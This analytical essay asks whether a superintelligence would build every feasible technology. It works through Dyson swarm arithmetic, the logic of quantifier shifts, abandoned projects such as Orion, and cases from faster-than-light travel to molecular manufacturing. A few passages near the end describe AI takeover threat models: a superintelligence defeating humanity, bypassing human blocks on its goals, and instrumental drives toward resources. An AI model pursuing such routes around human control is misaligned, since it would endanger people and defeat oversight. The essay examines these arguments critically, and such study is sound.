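In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 ran much of the research on making a protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, an automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost per gram was 40 per cent lower than the previous best. This is a useful saving, but the companies tested only one protein and one production system. The model also needed thousands of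 measurements per round, so it was far from inferring the best recipe from a few observations.

Medicine is slower. In about 18 months, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug for it. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20 less. The groups were so small that the benefit is still uncertain, and only larger and longer trials can settle it. Better drug design might make such trials succeed more often, but it wouldn't make the patients' lungs change faster.

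In September 2026, Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then asked how much of the credit Claude deserved, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If those findings contributed, the discovery relied on years of laboratory work and is weak evidence about how many experiments an AI could avoid.

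A similar dispute surrounds the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, to work on a closely related problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Whether the AI benefited from their work affects who deserves credit for the proof, but not whether the proof is correct. In the enzyme case, the same question also affects whether the AI replaced any experiments at all.

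### What the comparison can show

AI progressed much faster in mathematics than in these laboratory projects, as we would expect if experiments were the main constraint. But mathematics also has unusually good feedback. Lean can check a formal proof automatically and point to the step that fails, so a system can try again at once. Sotala cites research by James Shanteau, who found that people become real experts in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. In clinical psychology and stockbroking, where feedback is poorer, experienced people often do little better than beginners. Better feedback may be part of why AI is ahead in mathematics. If so, quicker and more reliable laboratory results would close some of the gap, even if the number of experiments stayed the same.

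A theorem and a cheaper protein also can't be compared on a common scale, and companies in both fields are more likely to announce successes than failures. None of these systems is a superintelligence, so their need for 36,000 tests doesn't show that a better mind would need as many.

A more direct test would be to give an AI only the evidence available before a certain date and ask it to predict the results of later experiments. Penadés and his colleagues came close to this with a single question. With thousands of questions from many fields, researchers could estimate how often reasoning could have replaced an experiment. They could also see whether errors shrink as models improve. If the errors don't shrink, the missing information probably isn't in the earlier evidence, and a superintelligence would have to run those experiments too.

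## Would everything that can be built be built?

According to premise 4 of the strong claim, a superintelligence that has finished its experiments and has a correct design for a technology will build it. But it might not have enough material or energy, it might destroy itself first, or it might have no reason to build the technology.

Forecasts often leave out what it takes to build a technology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that superhuman AI agents will probably develop technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they start inventing things. Epoch AI thinks people should look harder at what such projects require, and uses a Dyson sphere as its example.

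### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how long it would take to build a Dyson swarm, a version of the sphere made of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Their material comes from the planet Mercury, and machines do all the work, including making more machines. They make five assumptions:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
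- A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector becomes usable power at the planet.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space. The rest goes on processing it or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning it into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 gigawatts and, under these assumptions, supplies 300 megawatts for lifting. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the machines can lift 33 kilograms a second. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over the whole swarm, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. One square kilometre of collector can therefore lift enough material in five years for about 670 more.

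If A(t) is the total area of collector at time t, it grows at the rate

A′(t) = rA(t − τ)

where r is about 134 per year and τ is the five-year delay. Power rises in five-year steps at first, because new collectors take that long to come into use. The steps then blur into exponential growth, and the area doubles about every eight and a half months. The full swarm is 4 × 10¹⁶ times larger than the first array, which is only about 55 doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and that most of it would leave in the last four years.

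The equation above gives about 36 years. It assumes 9 megajoules for every kilogram, even the last, when almost no gravity is left to overcome, but correcting that would shorten the estimate by only about half a year. Armstrong and Sandberg don't publish the equations behind their figure, so the rest of the difference between the two figures is unexplained. The simplified model is still useful for showing which assumptions matter most.

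| Change to the assumptions | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| Collectors supply a tenth as much power | 59 years |
| Processing takes 10 years | 63 years |
| Processing takes 50 years | About 240 years |
| Processing takes 500 years | About 1,800 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the time varies in proportion to the available energy, but in this model a tenfold loss of power less than doubles it. Weaker collectors add less in each round, and a few more rounds make up the difference, but a longer delay lengthens every round. The 500-year figure comes from a self-replicating space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would have needed that long to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly.

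Exponential growth makes some shortages almost irrelevant. If the project began with one square metre of panels instead of one square kilometre, it would take only 14 years longer. A superintelligence wouldn't need to own much industry at the start if its machines could copy themselves.

No existing machinery can do that without people. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a factory that would make its own power stations, materials and machines, but says a fully independent version is beyond present technology. It suggests that only a civilisation that already had a Dyson sphere might build one, which would reverse Armstrong and Sandberg's order. Armstrong and Sandberg answer this kind of doubt by pointing to living things. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, and they assume that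 people will eventually be able to do anything nature does. Living things make self-replication in general plausible, but they are weaker evidence for a machine that can refine metal on Mercury and finish a new collector in five years.

Other estimates are much longer. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), a swarm around Mars would take about fifty years from the first launch to match the world's power use in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply some seven trillion times as much. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) estimates that a full sphere would probably take much more than 1,000 years to build. It cites a calculation by Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed such structures, that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Part of the disagreement is about which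 planet to use, since taking Mercury apart would use only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 79 minutes.

### What doubling cannot remove

The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* identifies heat as a more serious problem. In the simplified model, the swarm would be sending about 10²⁴ watts to Mercury by the end. Even if only a tenth of that became heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 12,000 kelvin to radiate it away. That is twice as hot as the surface of the Sun, and no solid machine would survive it.

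The machinery can double every few months, but the planet's surface area is fixed, which limits how fast it can radiate heat. Once the surface is as hot as the equipment can stand, extra collectors don't help, and the work continues at a constant rate. If half the energy lifts material and the other half becomes heat, dismantling Mercury would take about 840 years at 2,000 kelvin, roughly where its rock and iron melt, and about 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

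The post also suggests getting around this by mining asteroids, which are spread out and so lose heat more easily, or by making thinner collectors. If the collectors were a hundred times lighter, the swarm would need only 1 per cent of Mercury and 1.7 per cent of the energy, and even at 2,000 kelvin the lifting would take about 14 years. So the figure of 31 years for the whole planet is probably far too low, but the heat problem doesn't rule out the swarm.

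The next limit, which is harder to avoid, is the speed of light. Once the swarm catches all the Sun's light, getting much more power requires reaching other stars. The region a civilisation can occupy expands no faster than light, so its volume grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Later still, the expansion of the universe stops the growth altogether. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes sent from here could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99 per cent of it, no matter how many probes are built.

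### Affordable one at a time

Suppose a civilisation will only ever have 100 units of energy, and three machines need 60, 50 and 30 units to build. It can build any one of them, or the 30-unit machine and one of the others. But the 60-unit and 50-unit machines together need 110 units, so it can never build all three.

The two statements that this example separates sound similar:

- For every technology, there is some plan under which the civilisation builds it.
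- There is some plan under which the civilisation builds every technology.

If B(P, T) means "plan P leads to technology T", the first is ∀T ∃P B(P, T) and the second is ∃P ∀T B(P, T). Logicians call inferring the second from the first a quantifier shift, and it is a mistake unless a further premise supports it. Showing that a superintelligence has the resources to build each technology on a list establishes only that each could be built, while the strong claim needs a single history in which they all are.

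The mistake is often harmless. Matter can be reused, so a civilisation could take one machine apart and build the next from the pieces, and the strong claim requires only that it have each technology at some time. Energy can be used only once, but one second of the Sun's output would supply the world's energy use at the 2019 rate for about 650,000 years. With that much energy available, medicines, materials and ordinary machines would hardly compete with each other for it.

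A civilisation would build very large projects if it could power them with spare energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching fusion probes to every reachable galaxy would take six hours of a Dyson swarm's full power, though in practice they expect a civilisation to use spare energy for the launch. However, they assume that the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's power, and people might well prefer to use that energy for something else.

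A defender could say that a superintelligence has a technology as soon as it knows how to make it, even if it never makes it. Bostrom's view of technology as useful information supports this, and a system could store all three designs in the example above. But after it had spent 60 units on the first machine, it would lack the capability to make the 50-unit one, even though it knew how.

### Surviving long enough

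An early invention could destroy its makers, who would then never build anything else. Bostrom's completion conjecture allows for this, because it applies only if research doesn't effectively stop.

The strong claim has no such condition. It covers any sufficiently capable intelligence, so a superintelligence that destroyed itself with one invention before developing the rest would refute it. Adding "if it survives" would fix this, but we could then no longer use the claim to predict what a superintelligence will have without also knowing how likely it is to survive.

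Whether a superintelligence would build everything it could may depend on the order of its inventions. Suppose 100 of them each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it first spread to several planets, and this cut each risk to 0.1 per cent, its chance would be about 90 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg, who consider self-replicating machines, AI and very fast projectiles risky, similarly suggest that a civilisation could settle its solar system before developing them, so that one disaster would not be enough to end it.

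A superintelligence would presumably also be better than people at spotting dangers in advance. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it wouldn't. But such calculations can leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A more careful mind would make fewer such mistakes, and it might avoid the rest by refusing to run tests it couldn't fully predict, but then it wouldn't learn what those tests would have taught it.

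Some choices permanently rule out later ones, even if nobody dies. Galaxies are moving out of reach, so a civilisation that stayed at home for a few billion years would lose the chance to build anything that needed their matter. This could happen even if its research never stopped, so the case would still meet Bostrom's condition. His conjecture would then hold only if nothing that large counts as an important basic capability.

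### Machines that people gave up

People sometimes decide not to build something they could build. Between 1958 and 1965, a team at General Atomic worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft that would drop nuclear bombs behind it and be pushed forward as the blasts hit a huge metal plate. In 1959 they used ordinary explosives to fly a one-metre model to a height of about 56 metres. Freeman Dyson, a member of the team, was convinced that the full-size ship would work. But NASA preferred chemical rockets, and in 1963 the United States signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The project lost its funding two years later. Dyson wrote that this was the first time in modern history that politics had suppressed a major expansion of human technology.

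Nobody tested Orion with a nuclear explosion, so we can't be sure he was right about the ship. Project Pluto, an American plan for a cruise missile with a nuclear-powered jet engine, got further. In May 1964 the engine ran at full power on a test stand in Nevada for about five minutes. The government cancelled the project six weeks later. Ballistic missiles could already do the job, and Pluto would have spread radioactive exhaust over any friendly countries it crossed.

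A superintelligence might pass over technologies for the same reasons. If it had a good fusion rocket, it would have little use for Orion. Its aims could also be so unlike ours that it had no interest in whole fields of engineering. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario from Marcus Hutter in which digital minds live in a simulated world and want little from the physical one except more computers. They also note that laws, regulations and the equipment through which AI can act on the world will affect what it does. A superintelligence might therefore not be allowed to build something it wanted to build.

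### Would somebody build them anyway?

In 2018, more than half a century after the United States abandoned Project Pluto, its rival Russia announced that it was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile too. In October 2025 Russia said that one had flown 14,000 kilometres.

Armstrong and Sandberg rely on this kind of rivalry when they argue that advanced civilisations would spread through the universe. Restraint works only if every group that could expand chooses not to, or if someone stops the groups that try. Among those who might try, they mention people who want to fill the universe with value, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and minorities who just want to get away. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups have enough energy to leave. Even civilisations that would all prefer an empty universe might expand, because each would fear that another was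 about to.

Even without rivals, a superintelligence might have reason to build many technologies. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom have both argued that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as energy, computing power and better tools. A Dyson swarm would be useful to a system whose goal was to prove theorems and to one whose goal was to make paper clips.

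I find these arguments convincing for capabilities that are powerful and useful for many purposes, which are roughly the ones Bostrom's conjecture covers. They don't extend to every feasible technology. Nobody has to match a rival's invention if a cheaper one does the same job, and building a device that serves no one's goals brings no advantage.

Rivalry also doesn't support the strong claim. If a thousand groups want different things, someone will probably build any given device, but it doesn't follow that each group will build every device. If a single superintelligence came to dominate, there might be no other group left to build what it didn't want. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" across the universe to prevent others from escaping or expanding. Fear of being overtaken would then lead the group to build these probes, and the probes would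 block an unknown number of other technologies.

Astronomy offers a little evidence about whether civilisations build everything they can. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign that one did. Perhaps nobody else exists, or civilisations destroy themselves early, or long-distance probes are harder to make than they seem. Civilisations may also have chosen not to expand, though Armstrong and Sandberg find it implausible that so many unconnected ones would all make that choice. They add that visitors could probably have stayed hidden if they wanted to.

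## Which technologies do the limits rule out, and how much do they leave?

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence. The table shortens their list and adds an example of what each limit rules out.

| Kind of limit | What it covers | Something it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, and the limits on a computer's energy use, speed and memory | A galaxy-wide mind whose parts can consult each other within a second |
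| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run at their own pace | Observing directly, within a year, what a drug does to people over 40 years |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy don't permit every arrangement of matter, and building takes time and resources | A machine heavier than all the matter its makers could ever collect |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control | An exact forecast of next year's weather from observation alone |
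| Complexity theory | Some problems take too much computation, though often only in the worst cases | A fast method of playing perfect chess on boards of every size |
| Logic | Gödel's theorem and the halting problem | A program that can tell whether any given program will stop |

They admit that it's hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. In *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, James Pethokoukis suspects that they privately think it could. He points out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects advanced AI to bring asteroid mining and nuclear fusion.

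A list of general limits doesn't establish whether a cure for ageing is feasible. To rule out a cure, we would have to show that every possible treatment breaks some limit. We could show that a cure is feasible with just one treatment that breaks none, but we would also have to show that somebody could find it and make it.

### Five cases

We can learn more by taking one technology at a time. For each, we can ask whether it is allowed, reachable, findable and buildable.

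**Faster-than-light travel.** An object of mass m moving at speed v has energy mc²/√(1 − v²/c²). This grows without limit as v approaches c, so no engine could push a spacecraft to the speed of light. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a possible way round this, based on the fact that general relativity lets space stretch and shrink. A ship might sit still in a bubble while space contracted in front of it and expanded behind. But the bubble would need negative energy, which quantum theory seems to permit only in tiny amounts. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated that a bubble big enough for a ship would need negative energy equivalent to about ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. Later designs need far less, but nobody knows how to collect a useful amount.

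Even if physics allowed such a bubble, the crew couldn't send a signal to its front edge, so somebody might have to prepare the route in advance, travelling slower than light. Under relativity, people who could travel faster than light in any direction could also send messages into their own past. Most physicists take that as a strong reason to think faster-than-light travel is impossible.

**A month-ahead local weather forecast** would have to predict, from observation alone, whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon. If small errors grow as fast as many meteorologists believe, no instrument will ever make this possible. The AI forecasts that kept some skill for 33 days relied on hindsight. Forecasters can already say that next month will probably be warmer than usual, but that is much easier.

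**Halting human ageing** here means stopping a person's risk of dying from rising as they get older. That risk now doubles about every eight years. If it stayed at one in 1,000 per year, roughly the risk for a 30-year-old in a rich country, half of all people would live at least another 690 years.

The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid this, because it requires disorder to increase only in isolated systems. Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a living body takes in food and oxygen, uses them to rebuild its parts, and gets rid of disorder as waste. Hydra, a small freshwater animal, seems able to do this indefinitely. In 2014 Owen Jones and colleagues reported that its death rate in the laboratory doesn't rise with age.

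The biologists Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel argued in 2017 that ageing is inevitable in multicellular animals. Competition between cells removes the ones that work badly but also favours cancers, so a body that suppresses cancer keeps more badly working cells, and vice versa. However, their model covers only what happens inside the body, and doctors might be able to replace worn-out cells from outside. Cells also don't have to stay old. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka returned adult mouse cells to a state much like that of embryonic cells by switching on four genes.

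Finding a treatment would be harder than testing one, which might take less time than it sounds. Suppose 60-year-olds have a 1 per cent risk of dying each year. Over eight years, about 11 per cent of an untreated group would die as their risk rose with age, compared with 8 per cent of a treated group whose risk stayed at 1 per cent. A trial with about 1,300 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, but it would show only that the treatment had worked for eight years.

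**Emulating a particular brain** could mean running a mind with a certain person's memories and character, or predicting exactly what that person will do next. AI Impacts argues that exact prediction would fail within about a second where brain activity is chaotic. A mind with the same memories wouldn't have to match the person's brain so closely, but nobody knows how much detail it would need. Biologists have known since 1986 how the 302 neurons of one species of worm connect, but when AI Impacts reviewed the subject in 2023, nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm.

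In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a 1.4-million-gigabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain. A whole brain mapped the same way would take up about 1.7 trillion gigabytes. In an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, most neuroscientists thought that running a brain emulation would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. At the efficiency of today's chips, that would need between 100 kilowatts and a terawatt of power. A terawatt is more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

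Whether a superintelligence could reconstruct a brain also depends on whose brain it is. Isaac Newton's decayed long ago, and his letters don't record how his neurons connected, so a superintelligence would almost certainly lack the evidence.

| Technology | Allowed? | Reachable? | Findable? | Buildable? | Least certain step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light travel | Almost certainly not. It would need negative energy and permit messages to the past. | Perhaps not, even if allowed. Someone might have to prepare each route first. | Known designs are only mathematical sketches. | No. Nobody can collect enough negative energy. | Allowed |
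| Month-ahead local forecast | Probably not. Small errors may grow too fast. | Yes, if allowed. It needs only instruments and computers. | Unknown. Month-long skill has so far required hindsight. | Unknown. It would need far better measurements. | Allowed |
| Molecular manufacturing | Yes for proteins, which cells make. Probably for some stiff materials. | Probably, by way of proteins or microscope tips. | Unknown. Calculations cover single steps, not a whole factory. | Probably, if the first machines could make more. | Findable |
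| Halting human ageing | Probably. Hydra doesn't seem to age. | Probably. Biologists can already reset old cells. | Unknown. Nobody has a treatment, and tests take years. | Probably, if it needs only drugs or new cells. | Findable |
| Emulating a particular brain | Probably for a working mind, but not for exact prediction. | Perhaps, for a living or well-preserved brain. | Unknown. Nobody knows which details matter. | Perhaps. Estimates of the power needed differ by a factor of ten million. | Findable |

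Faster-than-light travel is the only one of these technologies that we can confidently rule out from known physics. For three of the others, the main uncertainty is whether anyone could find a design. Extra intelligence should help most with finding one, but a lack of evidence could also stop the search.

### Could machines build things molecule by molecule?

People have debated molecular manufacturing for longer, and in more technical detail, than most imagined technologies. The idea is to use tiny machines to guide reactive molecules into place. Eric Drexler made it famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he wrote that these "assemblers" would let people make almost anything natural law permits. His technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), defends the narrower claim that a desktop factory could use a limited set of reactions to make stiff, diamond-like products from simple chemicals.

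Nobody could build the factory, so Drexler relied on his method of theoretical applied science. He chose designs that were simple to analyse and checked whether they would still work with generous margins for error. One workable design is enough to show that something is possible, so he didn't need to find the best one.

The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made a similar argument in 1903, 54 years before anyone put a satellite into orbit. A rocket gains a speed of u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is its exhaust speed and m₀ and m₁ are its masses with full and empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. A rocket that weighs 8.5 times as much full as empty could therefore reach orbit. The equation shows that the goal isn't absurd,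 though it doesn't show how to build the rocket's pumps.

One of Drexler's main calculations concerns heat. Thermal motion makes a tiny arm tremble, and its tip typically strays by a distance of

σ = √(kT/s)

where s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, if s is 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, or roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is off by more than half that distance along one axis. It would fail about once in 6,000 attempts. If the arm were two and a half times stiffer, it would fail only about twice in a billion. Drexler had good reason to prefer very stiff materials.

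The factory would need a huge number of arms, but their small size makes this less of a problem. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each arm placed a million atoms per second, assembling a kilogram in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms. One of Drexler's designs for an arm contains only about four million atoms, so that many arms would weigh about a gram in total. If arms could make more arms, a single one would need 54 doublings to produce that many.

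Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article, he argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom around the site of a reaction, and that there wouldn't be room for them all. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were holding.

In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and didn't need them. Enzymes hold molecules in the right positions and let them react. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, follow genetic instructions to link up to about 20 amino acids per second.

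Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what it could make. He said that enzymes need water, and that living things don't make steel or crystals of silicon. He doubted that anyone could control a reaction without water just by pushing two molecules together, because the result also depends on the movements of many nearby atoms. Drexler answered that his factory would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring chosen molecules together and prevent many of the unwanted collisions that happen in a liquid. He said engineers could start with machines made of protein and use them to build better ones.

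Smalley's argument about fingers failed because it was about a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. He also overstated how much water enzymes need, since Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that many work in almost dry solvents. But he asked a good question about what molecular machines could make, because ribosomes prove only that they can make proteins, which are very different from diamond.

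Later work has answered part of that question:

- **Mechanical chemistry works on silicon.** Earlier in 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and his colleagues in Osaka had pulled a single atom out of a silicon surface with a microscope tip and put another one back, using only mechanical force. In 2008 members of the same group arranged atoms into the letters "Si" at room temperature.
- **Diamond looks possible in simulations.** Also in 2008, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published calculations for 65 sequences of reactions that might build diamond with nine kinds of tool. The calculations took about 100,000 hours of processor time, but they are not experiments.
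- **People can design molecular builders.** In 2013 David Leigh's group reported an artificial molecule that joins three amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each one.

In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such manufacturing, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. The physicist Richard Jones has questioned whether small diamond-like parts would keep their shape, since atoms at a surface often rearrange. He thinks engineers should instead copy biological machines, which are soft and use thermal motion.

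So mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds, which Smalley doubted. But nobody has shown that a machine could do this billions of times with few mistakes, or build another machine like itself. A superintelligence could check far more reactions by calculation than Freitas and Merkle did, because the relevant physics is well understood. But it would have to make its first tools with existing equipment.

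### Getting the same result another way

Some writers think it hardly matters which technologies are impossible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human ability is nowhere near the physical limits, and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity without being able to do everything.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that large gaps in cognitive ability tend to produce large gaps in practical power. He says that if we showed someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner, they couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. A superintelligence might likewise use methods that we wouldn't recognise as solutions even if it described them.

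Chollet, an AI researcher, cited a theorem that no way of solving problems beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the problems we face aren't a random selection. Suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, the chance that it lands heads next is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row it is 5/6. In a world where every sequence of flips was equally likely, neither this rule nor any other kind of learning would help. Our world has patterns, and we can't tell from the theorem how many of them humans have missed.

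The limits also matter less because there are often several ways to reach a goal. A system that couldn't break a cipher might steal the key, or read the message before anyone encrypts it. Switching methods works when a limit applies to one method, but not when it applies to the result itself.

No technology can send a message to another star faster than light. But travellers don't need to go faster than light to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun within their lifetimes. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, the journey would take just over four years by clocks on Earth and about ten weeks by clocks on the ship.

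The other cases also depend on what someone wants. A couple who want to stay dry at their wedding next month don't need a perfect forecast, because they can hire a tent. We can guess what a colleague will decide by studying her past decisions, without copying her brain. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb based on our own experience may even predict people better than a detailed simulation of their neurons. If diamond-building machines prove impossible, engineered bacteria might still make many useful materials. Ageing is harder to get around. There may be many treatments, but people would have to test all of them on ageing bodies.

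A bypass doesn't make the strong claim true, since a couple with a tent to keep off the rain still don't have the forecast. It gives more support to Bostrom's conjecture about basic capabilities. Bypasses matter most to the question of whether people could stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants, because people would have to block every route to its goal, including any they hadn't thought of.

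### How much better than humans could anyone be?

Critics of this view think that on many important tasks even a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people. AI Impacts uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. In its examples, noughts and crosses has no headroom, because most children learn to play it perfectly, while chess has plenty. Pinball has little headroom for planning many bounces ahead, though faster reactions would still help.

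In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives three reasons why human performance is limited: in chess, people can't calculate enough; in medical research, they lack knowledge; and in writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task. Extra computing power directly removes only the first limit.

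Another essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that events are falsifying the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting can improve. On his rough scale, the best AI forecasters at the time scored 30, just below professional human forecasters at 35, and the best human team scored between 40 and 50.

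Alexander was responding to Daniel Reeves, who thinks humans may already be near the limit. In 2010 Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. By one measure, professional forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from their questions, which are mostly about world politics, as markets removed from sports results.

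He then estimates what the best possible AI could add. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, such an AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 per cent. These figures could easily be wrong, because he bases them on loose comparisons, including one with chess, where programs can now give the best human players a handicap of more than two pawns.

An improvement of that size would make little difference to a single decision, but it can be worth a lot over many. Suppose someone wins 54 per cent of their even-money bets and stakes 8 per cent of their money on each. Their money will typically double after about 216 bets. If they win 62 per cent and stake 24 per cent, it will typically double after about 24. A superintelligence that made thousands of similar decisions could therefore gain a great deal from a small advantage, as long as it kept it. It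 might lose that advantage in a market, because other traders also look for patterns and respond to what they find.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think extra intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with short-term work. Engineers can judge a bridge from its design, but nobody can confidently judge a ten-year plan until someone has tried it, and by then many people will have affected the outcome in unpredictable ways. Barak and Edelman also object to comparing AI with unaided humans. They would instead compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they doubt the all-AI company would have much advantage.

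Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 but earned three times as much. AI Impacts replies that companies may accept a slightly lower score in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. The argument also doesn't fit well with the rise in company heads' average scores, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the largest, where strategy presumably involves more people and longer plans. Small differences between humans are also weak evidence about a system that far exceeds all of them.

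Heylighen argues more broadly that societies, markets and ecosystems don't supply enough reliable information for accurate prediction, though he grants that more computation greatly improves performance at chess and proving theorems. He says an AI can't supply the missing information by rewriting its own software. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system.

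This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could become all-powerful just by thinking, but it is weaker against a superintelligence with its own laboratories and sensors. Heylighen says no independent AI could gather the necessary data, because gathering it takes intuition, experience and values as well as computation, and people working with machines do it best. But he doesn't show that a much more capable AI would have to lack those qualities.

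He also argues that an AI could never list every obstacle to its plans. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings other kinds of decay. That is true, but builders have never needed a complete list. They prepare for the likely problems and repair any damage the others cause.

The five cases show that having little headroom is different from getting little benefit from extra intelligence. There is probably little headroom in forecasting local weather a month ahead or predicting a brain's activity from moment to moment, so the critics are probably right about those cases. But nobody can halt ageing, so the headroom there is enormous. We don't know how much a better mind could achieve before it needed new experiments, which is the question behind Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". Molecular manufacturing also has a lot of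 headroom, and thinking may contribute more to it than to halting ageing, because so much of the chemistry follows from known laws.

### Being limited and being powerful

A system can be bound by every limit in DeepMind's table and still be far more capable than humans. The limits mean that a superintelligence can't perform a task better than physics allows, but they don't establish how much better than humans it would be. For example, the fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 192 kilometres per second, and a ship 1,000 times faster would still be slower than light.

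A system far more capable than humans may also be unable to do a particular thing that we can't. Even if s is much greater than h, it may be far below m. Our technology would astonish someone from 1517, but we still can't stop ageing. On some tasks, no system can do better than a human. The best possible player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child, and the best possible chess player can't win with only a king.
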